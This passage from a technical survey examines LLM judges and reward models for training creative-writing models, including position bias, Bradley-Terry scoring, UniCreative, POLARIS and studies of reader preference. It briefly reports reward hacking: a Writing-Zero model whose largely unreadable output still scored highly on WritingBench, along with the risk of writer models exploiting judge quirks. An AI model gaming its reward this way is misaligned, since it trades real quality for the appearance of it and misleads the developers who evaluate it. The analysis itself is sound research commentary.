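A halo effect is harder to cancel. When a judge scores all the criteria in one call, its general impression of the text can influence every score, so the scores for five criteria may all reflect that one impression. In Sunkavalli's test, scoring each criterion in a separate call halved the effect but required more calls.

Several repairs target the noise and the ties:

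- **Repeated sampling.** Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 pick the best of four responses by rating each one. Averaging eight ratings per response raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5%, at five times the cost. Three ratings gave most of the benefit.
- **A score anchor.** They also put a response with its score in the judge's input, as an example of how to use the scale. This added 1 to 2 points to a single rating but almost nothing once they averaged eight.
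- **Probability-weighted ratings.** Before a judge outputs a rating, it computes a probability for every possible rating. Girrbach and colleagues use the average of the ratings, weighted by these probabilities. If poem A has a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 7, its score is 7.7. Poem B, with a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9, gets 8.3, although the most likely rating for both is 8. Such scores matched or beat ordinary ratings for most judges, with gains of up to 5 points in average accuracy.

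The large gain from averaging should be interpreted with care because Lail and Markham count every tie as an error. Breaking ties at random might have added up to ten points to the single rating's result. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having fewer ties rather than from the judge getting better at telling good responses from bad ones. The benchmark also contains no creative writing.

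Averaging can't remove a bias that every rating shares. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made marks more stable, but not as accurate as a second trained human marker's. Adjusting each judge's marks with 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment can correct. The adjustment works for harshness, but a judge that consistently scores ornate poems above plain ones would still do so afterwards.

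### Comparisons, order and cycles

A comparison asks which of two texts is better. For a group of *G* texts, the simplest way to get a number from the verdicts is to take each text's share of wins:

$$W_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(y_i \text{ beats } y_j)$$

A poem that beats five of the seven others in a group of eight scores 5/7. Scoring all eight poems this way takes 28 comparisons, whereas rating each one separately takes eight calls.

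The extra work of comparing responses can recover differences that ratings lose. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs by rating and by comparison. Ties fell from 59.8% with ratings to 3.9% with comparisons. Agreement with the reference scores, counting a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. When the ratings tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 picked the response with the higher reference score in 78.5% of comparisons. The advantage was less reliable when choosing the best of four responses with a limited number of calls.

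In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like responses sound in 47 languages, judges that saw two responses together and rated both did better than judges that rated one response with three scored examples as a guide. This suggests that a second text helps because it gives the judge a better reference point than scored examples do.

Comparisons also give criteria hidden weights, and the wording of the question can change them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) had small models choose between a story and a scrambled copy of it. Every model passed when asked which was "better". When asked which was "more creative", a version of Zephyr trained on example responses favoured unusual text, whether or not it was still a story.

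The order in which a judge sees two texts also affects its verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports reversal rates from 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama3-8B. A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict in half of the pairs, so Llama3-8B's choices depended more on position than on content.

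The usual fix is to ask the judge twice, once with the texts in each order, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and brings back some of the ties that comparisons were meant to avoid. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that the loss is small because most reversals occur when two texts are about equally good. The study tested six judges on school texts and student essays with human ratings. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart in quality, but in only 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts overall, but its ranking of the texts still matched the human ranking almost as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%.

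This is less reassuring for training, because eight poems by the same writer model for the same query are likely to be close in quality, and judges are likely to reverse many of those pairs. GRPO can still turn these small, unreliable differences into large advantages.

Repeating a comparison also helps with random variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. It took 11 repetitions for a majority vote to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, so the test is demanding but realistic for poems from the same writer model.

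Verdicts can also form a cycle, in which each of three texts beats one of the others. This can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose it prefers whichever poem is ahead on more criteria:

| Poem | Address | Particulars | Emotional depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| R | 7 | 5 | 9 |

Q beats P on particulars and emotional depth, R beats Q on address and emotional depth, and P beats R on address and particulars. These verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking fits all three, although P, Q and R have the same average rating. Averaged ratings can't form a cycle because numbers can always be put in order.

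How common cycles are depends on the method. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found more of these inconsistencies in pairwise ranking than in other methods, and fewer with GPT-4o than with a small Llama model. Brocai and Becker, who counted contradictory verdicts as ties, found practically no full cycles. But in 4% to 29% of triples, the first text tied with the second and the second with the third, while the first and third did not tie. This need not be an error, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) deals with cycles by comparing every model with every other and fitting scores to all the results. The usual formula for this is Bradley-Terry, which also underlies most scalar reward models.

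### Scores fitted to human choices

With *r* for a text's score, the Bradley-Terry formula is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

To train a scalar reward model, developers show it pairs in which a person chose one text and rejected the other. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(q, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(q, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

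Suppose a reader chose poem B. The loss then depends on how far the model's score for B is above its score for A:

| Score of B minus score of A | Predicted chance that a reader prefers B | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| +2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Training therefore changes the model most when it got the pair badly wrong. If 70 of 100 readers chose B and 30 chose A, the total loss would be lowest when B's score is higher than A's by log(70/30), or about 0.85. The readers don't have to say how much better B is, because the model learns this from how often they agree.

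The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same query. Adding 5 to the scores of all poms for one query leaves it unchanged, so if an elegy scores 3.1 and a limerick for another query scores 2.4, we can't conclude that the elegy is better of its kind. This isn't a problem within a GRPO group, where all the responses are to the same query.

A scalar reward model still weights different qualities of a poem, but nobody can read those weights. If it scores poem B above poem A, the reason might be the house keys in the fridge or the extra line. A developer who suspects the extra line has no criterion to delete and has to test the model with altered poems. Hu and colleagues add that such models are often poorly calibrated and generalize badly to new queries.

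The same formula can be fitted to a judge's comparisons, with an extra term for position. *OSCAR* (2026) uses a calculation to show why the term matters. In it, the judge has a sensitivity to quality of 1 and an equally strong preference for the first text, and the better text comes first in 40% of the comparisons. Without the position term, the estimated sensitivity is 0.53, which makes the judge look much less able to recognize quality than it is. Adding the term gives the correct estimate. This correction works for scores based on many comparisons, but it can't show which individual verdicts were decided by the order.

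### CE-RM: ratings learned from pairs

Most human preference data consists of pairs, but a training run takes less compute with a model that rates texts one at a time. CE-RM-4B, which Hu and colleagues trained to write better criteria, also uses pairs to learn how to rate single texts. After writing criteria for a query, it scores a text from 0 to 5 on each, then gives an overall score from 0 to 10. It decides how important each criterion is instead of averaging the scores, so the weights can change from one text to the next even when the criteria stay the same.

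Hu and colleagues built their training data from a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs. They kept roughly 29,000 that a small model judged wrongly or inconsistently, and sampled 12,000 of them across different types of task. A larger model, Qwen3-Max, then wrote three sets of criteria for each query and scored both responses three times with each set. They kept a pair only if, under at least one set, all three scores for the preferred response were higher than all three for the rejected one. About 5,700 pairs passed. This filter removes many wrong labels, but it would also remove a pair of poems if readers preferred one for a quality that none of the three sets of criteria captured.

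The pair labels supply rewards for single ratings as well as for the criteria. Suppose CE-RM rates the preferred poem twice, at 8 and 7, and the rejected poem twice, at 7.5 and 6. Each rating earns the share of the other poem's ratings that it is on the correct side of:

| Rating | Comparison with the other poem's ratings | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred poem, 8 | Above both | 1 |
| Preferred poem, 7 | Above 6 only | 0.5 |
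| Rejected poem, 7.5 | Below 8 only | 0.5 |
| Rejected poem, 6 | Below both | 1 |

Equal ratings earn no reward, which discourages the model from giving every poem an 8. But the labels don't show how good either poem is, so ratings of 3 and 2 would earn the same reward as 8 and 7. Hu and colleagues suggest adding some texts with reliable human scores as anchors.

CE-RM-4B averaged 77.4 on five reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the next-best rating model, which has twice as many parameters. Some larger comparison models did better on individual benchmarks. On RM-Bench, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 82.8 to CE-RM's 79.8. Averaging four ratings raised CE-RM's overall result to 80.2.

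The results for creative writing come from training. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on general queries, using different reward models and groups of eight responses, and tested it on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard:

| Reward model | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B, a larger rating model | 39.4 |
| Similar to CE-RM, but writes criteria after reading each response | 39.9 |
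| CE-RM-4B | 49.1 |

The margins of error are about 2 points. The model that wrote its criteria after reading, and so allowed principle drift, was 9 points behind. This gap is much larger than the one or two points that fixed criteria gained on most benchmarks, although the two reward models were trained separately and may differ in other ways. A language model also scored the ArenaHard responses, so the result doesn't show that human readers would prefer the stories.

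Repeated sampling helped here too. With groups of four responses, the creative-writing score was 42.9 with one CE-RM rating per response and 48.0 with the average of four. With groups of eight and single ratings, it was 49.1, so averaging four ratings helped about as much as doubling the group size.

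## Training a writer model on a reference-free reward

UniCreative, which Wei and colleagues published in April 2026, applies these methods to creative writing. Its reward model writes criteria from the query alone and compares texts in pairs, and GRPO uses the results to train the writer model. Wei and colleagues also want the same writer model to plan long texts and write short ones without a plan, because they think a novel needs an outline but an outline spoils a greeting or a slogan.

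### How AC-GenRM picks a winner

The reward model, AC-GenRM, works in two steps. A critic reads the query and writes five criteria in WritingBench's format. A judge then reads the query, the criteria and two texts, and picks the better one. Its instructions are to compare the texts on every criterion silently and output only the winner's label. A developer can therefore read the criteria but can't see which of them decided the verdict, although Wei and colleagues present the reward as explainable.

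The criteria are also less specific than they could be. For the query "Blessings for a friend's daughter's wedding", the critic wrote criteria for emotional resonance, creativity, conciseness, cultural appropriateness and beauty of language. Four of these closely follow the critic's instructions, which recommend conciseness, uniqueness, emotional impact and aesthetic appeal for all short creative texts. The descriptions mention the wedding, but the criteria are still close to a checklist for the genre.

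Wei and colleagues trained AC-GenRM on about 43,000 pairs of stories from LitBench and 6,000 examples from Blessing, a dataset of short Chinese greetings. The model learned to output the label of the preferred text in each pair. The researchers swapped the order of the texts half the time so that position did not predict the answer.

The 8-billion-parameter version agrees with LitBench's labels in 80.7% of pairs, up from 68.8% before training. This is probably agreement with people, and Wei and colleagues seem to be mistaken in describing it as agreement with proprietary language models. Their table also gives 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 70.2% for GPT-4.1, which match the figures that LitBench reports for those models' agreement with human labels.

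Those people were Reddit users voting on stories, but the abstract claims close alignment with "expert evaluations". Wei and colleagues report no human evaluation of their own in the main text or appendix. The figure is good evidence that AC-GenRM learned what LitBench's voters like, but the paper gives little evidence for its claim about experts.

### Six texts and their random opponents

For each query, the writer model produces six texts. The training procedure removes any outlines so that AC-GenRM evaluates only the finished writing, then pairs each text with a random opponent from the other five. A text receives a reward of +2 if AC-GenRM prefers it to its opponent and −2 if not. This takes six comparisons per query, instead of the fifteen needed to compare every pair.

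Suppose the judge is consistent, so that its verdicts fit a single ranking. The text ranked *k* beats the 6 − *k* texts below it and loses to the rest, so its chance of winning is (6 − *k*)/5:

| Rank | Chance of winning | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +2.0 |
| 2 | 80% | +1.2 |
| 3 | 60% | +0.4 |
| 4 | 40% | −0.4 |
| 5 | 20% | −1.2 |
| 6 | 0% | −2.0 |

On average, the rewards follow the ranking exactly, but within any one group they are noisy because the texts face different opponents. The fourth-best text gets a higher reward than the third-best in 16% of groups, the same reward in 48%, and a lower one in only 36%. This noise averages out over thousands of queries, but it slows learning.

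The method avoids the ties that make ratings uninformative. With a consistent judge, the best text always wins and the worst always loses, so the six rewards can't all be equal. But six equally good greetings also produce winners and losers. If three win and three lose, the winners get an advantage of +1 and the losers get −1, however small the differences between them.

The training curves suggest that AC-GenRM still has some preference for one position. If order didn't affect its verdicts, the comparison rewards would average zero, because any two texts are equally likely to be drawn as each other's opponent, and the two results cancel. The penalties described below can only lower the average. Yet Wei and colleagues report that the average reward rose to about +0.3 for the two larger writer models, which by their formula means that the text being scored won at least 57.5% of its comparisons.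 This would happen if the judge favoured one position and the scored text always appeared there. Such a preference raises the whole group's rewards, and GRPO largely cancels out that increase, but some verdicts still depend on position rather than quality.

### Penalties for planning and length

Each query counts as either long-form or short-form. A long-form text without an outline loses 5 points, and so does a short-form text with one. Winning a comparison earns 2 points and losing earns −2, so the penalty outweighs the result of the comparison. A long-form story that wins but has no outline earns 2 − 5 = −3, which is less than the −2 for one that loses but has an outline.

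Suppose five of six ghost stories have outlines, and the one without wins its comparison:

| Stories | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two with outlines that win | +2 | +1.39 |
| Three with outlines that lose | −2 | −0.57 |
| One without an outline that wins | −3 | −1.07 |

Training then discourages the story without an outline more than the other five, even if it is the best of the six. The penalty only has an effect when a group contains stories both with and without outlines. If all six lacked outlines, each would lose 5 points and the advantages would stay the same.

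There is also a length penalty of up to 5 points, which grows the further a long-form text falls below a minimum or a short-form text exceeds a maximum. A greeting that is far enough over the maximum will therefore earn less than any greeting of acceptable length without an outline.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the writer model chose the right mode for 400 queries. Training raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model from 74.5% to 91.4% and that of the 4-billion-parameter model from 69.8% to 89.4%, but lowered that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 64.7% to 56.8%. They describe the larger models' improvement as an emergent "meta-cognitive" ability, but a simpler explanation is that these models learned to apply a rule in the prompt more reliably. The published writing prompt already tells the model to outline stories and reports and forbids outlines for greetings and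 slogans, and the penalty enforces this rule. The larger models improved even on harder queries such as "Write a 'Recipe' for disaster", which counts as short-form because the recipe is a joke.

The evidence that outlines help in the right places is anecdotal. Wei and colleagues show a ghost story written without an outline, in which the clock strikes six, then seven, then eight without much logic, and a slogan for Zen Buddhism that became a lecture after a six-point plan. They don't report a training run without the penalties, so it is unclear whether the rule improves the writing.

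### What UniCreative's results show

The scores rose for all three sizes of writer model. In the table below, WritingBench scores are out of 100, and the last column is the share of greetings rated "excellent".

| Writer model | WritingBench, all domains | Literature and art | Short greetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.06 → 73.65 | 58.13 → 68.54 | 64.2% → 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.35 → 77.36 | 64.38 → 72.61 | 74.0% → 91.4% |
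| Qwen3-8B | 77.11 → 82.42 | 73.68 → 80.80 | 68.0% → 93.6% |

These are large gains, and the two bigger models improved more in literature and art than they did overall. But the tests have a lot in common with the training. WritingBench scores texts by the same kind of generated criteria as AC-GenRM, and Wei and colleagues used WritingBench's method to create additional training queries. The greetings test comes from the same dataset that was used to train AC-GenRM on which greetings people prefer.

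AC-GenRM and WritingBench's critic overlap only partly. AC-GenRM learned to judge mainly from LitBench's stories, while the critic learned from a larger model's scores, so a writer model that merely exploited AC-GenRM's quirks would not necessarily have scored well with the critic. Training improved the writing as judged by these two related scorers, but the results don't show that readers would notice the improvement.

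They also don't show which part of UniCreative was responsible. Wei and colleagues didn't train the same writer model with a different reward model, so the contribution of the criteria is unknown. They explain the greetings by saying that forced planning had held the untrained models back. This fits poorly with their own figures, in which Qwen3-8B scored 43.6% when it answered directly and 68.0% when it reasoned first, although reasoning isn't the same as outlining.

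A high WritingBench score is weak evidence of good writing. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model whose responses became largely unreadable, yet it scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, higher than any other model they tested.

### Other ways to reward a group

The idea of comparing texts from the same group also comes from *Writing-Zero*. It randomly draws one text from each group of sixteen as the opponent for the whole group. Texts that beat the opponent get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, with no further normalization. With a consistent judge, a better text can get a lower reward than a worse one in UniCreative, but not in *Writing-Zero*, because all texts face the same opponent. If the opponent is very good or very bad, though, nearly all texts get the same reward, so Jia and colleagues skip lopsided groups. With a consistent judge, their threshold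 keeps a group only if the opponent ranks from 5th to 13th, which has a 9 in 16 chance of happening. They also considered using the best text from an earlier round as the opponent, but the writer model soon produces better texts than that one.

Their reward model reads both texts, writes principles and a critique, and scores each text from 0 to 10. It is not very accurate, picking the text that people preferred in 57.5% of pairs of cultural and creative writing and 54.8% of pairs of everyday messages, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for a scalar reward model. But it produced the better results in training. Two writer models were trained from the same base model, and the one trained with comparisons scored 3.84 on an in-house test, while the one trained with the scalar model, which wrote the unreadable responses, scored 2.83.

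The difference was smaller when Jia and colleagues started from a model that could already follow instructions. In a human evaluation of 166 responses, the model trained with comparisons gave a better response than the starting model in 47 cases and a worse one in 13. Compared with a version trained with the scalar model, its responses were better in 28 cases, worse in 18 and about equal in 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

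RLMR, the method with the slogan that had to start with X, combines a quality score with checks on explicit constraints. The quality score comes from a scalar reward model that Liao and colleagues trained on 200,000 pairs with human labels, and another language model checks the constraints. UniCreative's planning penalty is always 5, but RLMR calculates a new penalty for each group. If *k* of *n* texts break a constraint, and the best of these *k* has the score *r*_max, the smallest sufficient penalty is

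$$\delta = \frac{n(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n-k}$$

where γ is how far below the group's new mean every rule-breaking text must end up. In their example, three texts have scores that add up to 19, the one that breaks a constraint has an 8, and γ is 1. The penalty is (3 × 9 − 19)/2 = 4. The offending text drops to 4, the mean drops to 5, and the text's advantage is negative.

RLMR's penalty is milder than UniCreative's in one respect. A text that breaks a constraint is guaranteed a negative advantage, but a lively slogan with one word too many can still rank above a dull one that follows the rules. If every text breaks a constraint, *n* − *k* is zero and no penalty works, so RLMR discards the group. It also discards groups in which all scores are very high or very low. Without this filter, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.34 on WritingBench, compared with 7.93 for the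 full method and 7.13 for a simple average of quality and compliance. In a human evaluation of 200 items, annotators preferred RLMR to training on quality alone in 45.5% of comparisons and to the simple average in 33.5%. They could also declare a tie, so percentages below 50% don't mean that RLMR lost.

The storytelling reward model in *Rewarding Creativity*, from January 2026, has better human evidence. It takes an outline, character profiles and the plot so far, then compares two possible continuations. Training began with more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a reasoned verdict on each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept about 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice. The model was first trained to imitate this reasoning. It was then trained on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models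 agreed, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This stage gave extra weight to mistakes made with high confidence and correct verdicts made with low confidence. An appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, so it is unclear how much of the data came from human judgments.

On 500 new pairs, this reward model agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then used it to train a 72-billion-parameter writer model, comparing the stories in each group with one random story, as in *Writing-Zero*. On 300 new queries, human annotators preferred the trained model's stories in 59.1% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 25.4%.

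*Rewarding Creativity* includes a comparison between two writer models that differ only in the reward model used to train them, which UniCreative does not. Stories from the writer model trained with written verdicts won 62.7% of the time against stories from the one trained with a scalar reward model. This is direct evidence that the choice of reward model affects what people think of the stories. The scalar model was a weak baseline, though, since it agreed with screenwriters only 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

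Each update trains this writer model both to increase its reward and to imitate excerpts from published novels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the novels, and there was no run without them for comparison, although *POLARIS* did include such a run.

### POLARIS: a detailed rubric and human stories

Rajendhran and colleagues tested whether they could cheaply train a small model to write long stories. They trained Qwen3.5-9B using 1,388 stories from 100 anthologies. The training took 48 hours on four GPUs and cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

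They chose a judge with a fixed rubric over a trained reward model for several reasons. A single learned score doesn't show which qualities improved. A trained reward model also needs its own data and training, and it can become outdated as the writer model's stories drift away from the texts it learned from. The judge instead scores each dimension of the rubric separately and quotes evidence from the story:

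| Part of the rubric | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Six strengths | Fulfilling the query, plot and pacing, characters, voice, scenes, thematic and emotional richness | 0 to 100 |
| Ten faults | Violating the query, incoherence, generic language, too much summary, too much explanation, drift, weak dialogue, mechanical errors, predictability, overwrought language | 0 to −151 |
| Anything else | Merits and faults that the other dimensions miss | −8 to 8 |

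The total can range from −159 to 108, so a story can lose more for its faults than it can gain for its strengths. A cautious story that gains 50 points for strengths and loses 10 for faults scores 40, the same as an ambitious one that gains 85 and loses 45. Like CE-RM's final adjustment, the last part of the rubric lets the judge credit something the list doesn't cover, but with a limit of 8 points.

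Most of the dimensions come from research on narrative and advice from writing workshops and editors. Rajendhran and colleagues added overwrought language as a fault after noticing that models trained towards the strengths began to write purple prose. Researchers can correct a fixed rubric in this way during development, but they don't have time to correct thousands of query-specific ones.

The reward starts with the judge's score divided by 108. Rajendhran and colleagues subtract penalties for repetition, wrong length and near-empty output, then scale the reward down for short stories, which have fewer sentences for the judge to find fault with. Suppose the query asks for 2,000 words and the judge gives a story 36 points. At full length, the reward is 36/108 = 0.33. If the story has only 1,000 words, the length penalty subtracts 0.32 and the scaling multiplies the remainder by 0.71, leaving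 a reward of about 0.01.

### Why put human stories back in?

If the writer model learns only from its own stories, the most it can do is favour the better ones, and it learns less as their scores become more alike. Rajendhran and colleagues add a published story to each group, which gives the model a high-scoring example it would not have produced itself. Because the writer model reasons before it writes, Gemini 3 Flash generates a plausible chain of reasoning for the published story.

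The published story's advantage is its score minus the mean score of the writer model's five stories, divided by the standard deviation of those five scores and multiplied by a weight. The weight rises to its maximum of 0.4 over the first 15 of the 160 training steps. Suppose the writer model's stories score 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38, and the published story scores 0.60. At full weight, the published story's advantage is 3.68, while the best of the five has an advantage of 1.41. If the five scores were twice as far apart, the published story's advantage would fall to 1.84. The published story therefore has the most influence when the writer model's own stories score almost the same and comparing them provides the least information for training.

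The same formula could penalize human writing if the judge scored the writer model's stories highly enough. A published story that scored below the mean would get a negative advantage, and training would make prose like it less likely. This should be uncommon with a small model, since the published stories in the test set averaged 68.7 points and those by POLARIS-9B, the trained model, averaged only 52.1. But GPT-5.4's stories averaged 72.4, higher than the published ones, although GPT-5.4 was also the judge.

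To separate the effect of the human stories from that of the rubric, Rajendhran and colleagues trained one version with the rubric alone, using six of its own stories per group. They trained another to imitate the published stories directly, with no reward. GPT-5.4 scored the results on the same rubric, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them on WritingBench's English literature queries:

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Rubric score, all lengths | Rubric score, 8,000–12,000 words | WritingBench |
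|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | −11.8 | 6.8 |
| Imitation of human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 2.7 |
| Rubric reward | 49.7 | 37.7 | 7.8 |
| Rubric reward and human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 7.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the rubric. The human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 for the longest stories, even though no training story was longer than 4,000 words. Each version was trained only once, so the overall difference could be due to chance. A model trained directly to imitate the same human stories wrote much worse and produced more than twice as many words as requested. Human stories seem to help only as a small addition to the reward, although a different imitation set-up might have done better.

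The score on EQ-Bench Longform, a separate rubric with twelve qualities, also rose, from 42.6 to 59.8, though Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that the two rubrics overlap a good deal. For the longest requests, POLARIS-9B wrote only 72% of the requested words, compared with 88% for the untrained model, so some of the gain in quality came with shorter stories. On WritingBench, scores for plot development rose from 6.36 to 8.57, but those for poetry fell from 7.50 to 6.97. There were only a handful of poems, so the drop may not be real, but a rubric about plot, scenes and characters does little to train a model to write better poetry.

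Two annotators compared the models blind on 60 pairs of queries and responses. POLARIS-9B won 67.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, counting a tie as half a win (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%). It won 51.2% against Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. The annotators agreed only moderately, and not every response was a story; one was the background section of a study on supermarket software. The comparison still provides a kind of evidence that UniCreative lacks, because the annotators were not applying the training rubric.

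The annotators praised the distinctive voice of POLARIS-9B's stories, but complained about heavy, jargon-filled language and contradictory details. In one story, a hacker on a first date thinks of the woman opposite as "Date target: Sarah". One annotator liked this detail but found the story illogical and buried under jargon. The rubric penalizes both overwrought language and incoherence, but overwrought language was still one of the dimensions that improved least in training.

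Training on published stories also raises the risk that the model will reproduce them. Rajendhran and colleagues prompted POLARIS-9B with 500 of its training queries and found no copied passage of 50 tokens or more. When they also supplied the chain of reasoning from training and the first 50 to 200 tokens of the story, the model reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly in 6% to 7% of cases. Some of these stories may have been in the base model's training data, since about a fifth of the stories used to train POLARIS-9B date from the first half of the twentieth century. They publicly release only the version trained without human stories and restrict the other to academic research.

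## Human preference as the standard: whose preference, and how consistent

The Reddit voters behind AC-GenRM's training data, the screenwriters in *Rewarding Creativity* and the two annotators who read POLARIS-9B's stories all supplied what papers call human preference. But a Reddit user upvotes a story after choosing to open it, whereas a paid annotator reads whatever comes next. A reward model trained on one group's choices learns that group's taste, so it matters which group it was. "People prefer it" can mean at least four things:

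| Meaning | Typical evidence | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| It is popular | Upvotes, sales | How many people come across the text, and what they know about its author |
| Paid lay readers choose it | Ratings or comparisons by people recruited online | Little time, and no stake in the text |
| Trained writers choose it | Comparisons by writers, editors or teachers | The taste of a particular school or profession |
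| It satisfies the person who asked | Rarely recorded | A purpose that nobody else may know |

Popularity and lay readers' choices give different rankings of AI and human fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) cites a blind *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by AI and by people, and the AI passages got 54% of the preferences. Yet *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* (Holloway) reports that when Chakrabarty studied more than 14,000 self-published titles, those with signs of AI generation sold less than those by human authors. Both results can be true because book buyers see the cover, the author's name and the reviews before reading a line, while quiz takers see only the passage. Upvotes, which supply LitBench's labels, come from people who have at least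 opened the story, but they also depend on how many people open it.

### Six stories and 1,682 readers

*Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026, *Judgment and Decision Making*) separates the effect of a text from the effect of its supposed author. In the study, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was a person or an AI system, and for some readers this was false. The readers then rated the story's quality and how engaging and absorbing they found it.

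On average, readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Believing that the author was human raised ratings by about 3%. The human label helped both kinds of story, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Weisberg guesses that the AI stories were easier to process, partly because they usually stated their themes outright.

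The study is weak evidence about AI fiction in general because it includes only three stories of each kind. With about 280 readers per story, it measures readers' ratings of these six stories fairly precisely, but the large number of readers makes the result look more general than it is. If AI and human writers were equally good and each pairing were decided by chance, ChatGPT would still win all three pairings one time in eight. For comparing two kinds of writing, many texts with a few readers each are usually better than a few texts with many readers.

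The follow-up experiments show how much the results can depend on the texts. Another 905 people each read two stories on the same theme and guessed which one a person had written. They were right 52% of the time in one experiment but only about 39% in the other. If the participants were split evenly between the experiments, 39% is too far below 50% to be chance, so readers in that experiment tended to mistake ChatGPT's story for the human one. People who knew AI systems well guessed more accurately than others, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

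Most other research on the authorship label finds that it matters. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who gave lower ratings to texts they believed came from AI. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect in short fiction, with average ratings of 4.72 for stories with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. But it had only about 250 readers. With three groups of equal size, the 0.20 difference between the two labels has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the study can't rule out a penalty as small as the one at Villanova.

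The label may also affect readers' ratings more than their behavior. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a story with one label or the other. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it.

All this is a reason to hide authorship from annotators when collecting preference labels. A reward model receives only the text, so if annotators mark a story down because they know a machine wrote it, the model will learn to associate the lower rating with features of the prose.

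### Where trained writers and general readers disagree

In Chakrabarty's early work, experts clearly favoured human fiction. Creative writing professors, literary agents and trained authors applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, all based on the same 12 one-sentence plots. The human stories passed far more of the tests, as Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) recount in *The Reader is the Metric*. This result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and few human writers get into *The New Yorker*. Results also depend heavily on which human writers the models are compared with. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024) notes that models mostly fell behind professionals, but that a comparison with average writers found no significant difference in creativity as rated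 by non-experts or GPT-4.

Chakrabarty and colleagues later gave experts and lay readers the same texts, which makes the disagreement between the two groups easier to interpret. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and sample passages. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then read pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without being told which was which, and chose the better-written one. The writers never judged their own work.

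| AI text | Chosen by MFA-trained readers | Chosen by general readers |
|---|---|---|
| From a prompted model | 27% | 57% |
| From a fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |

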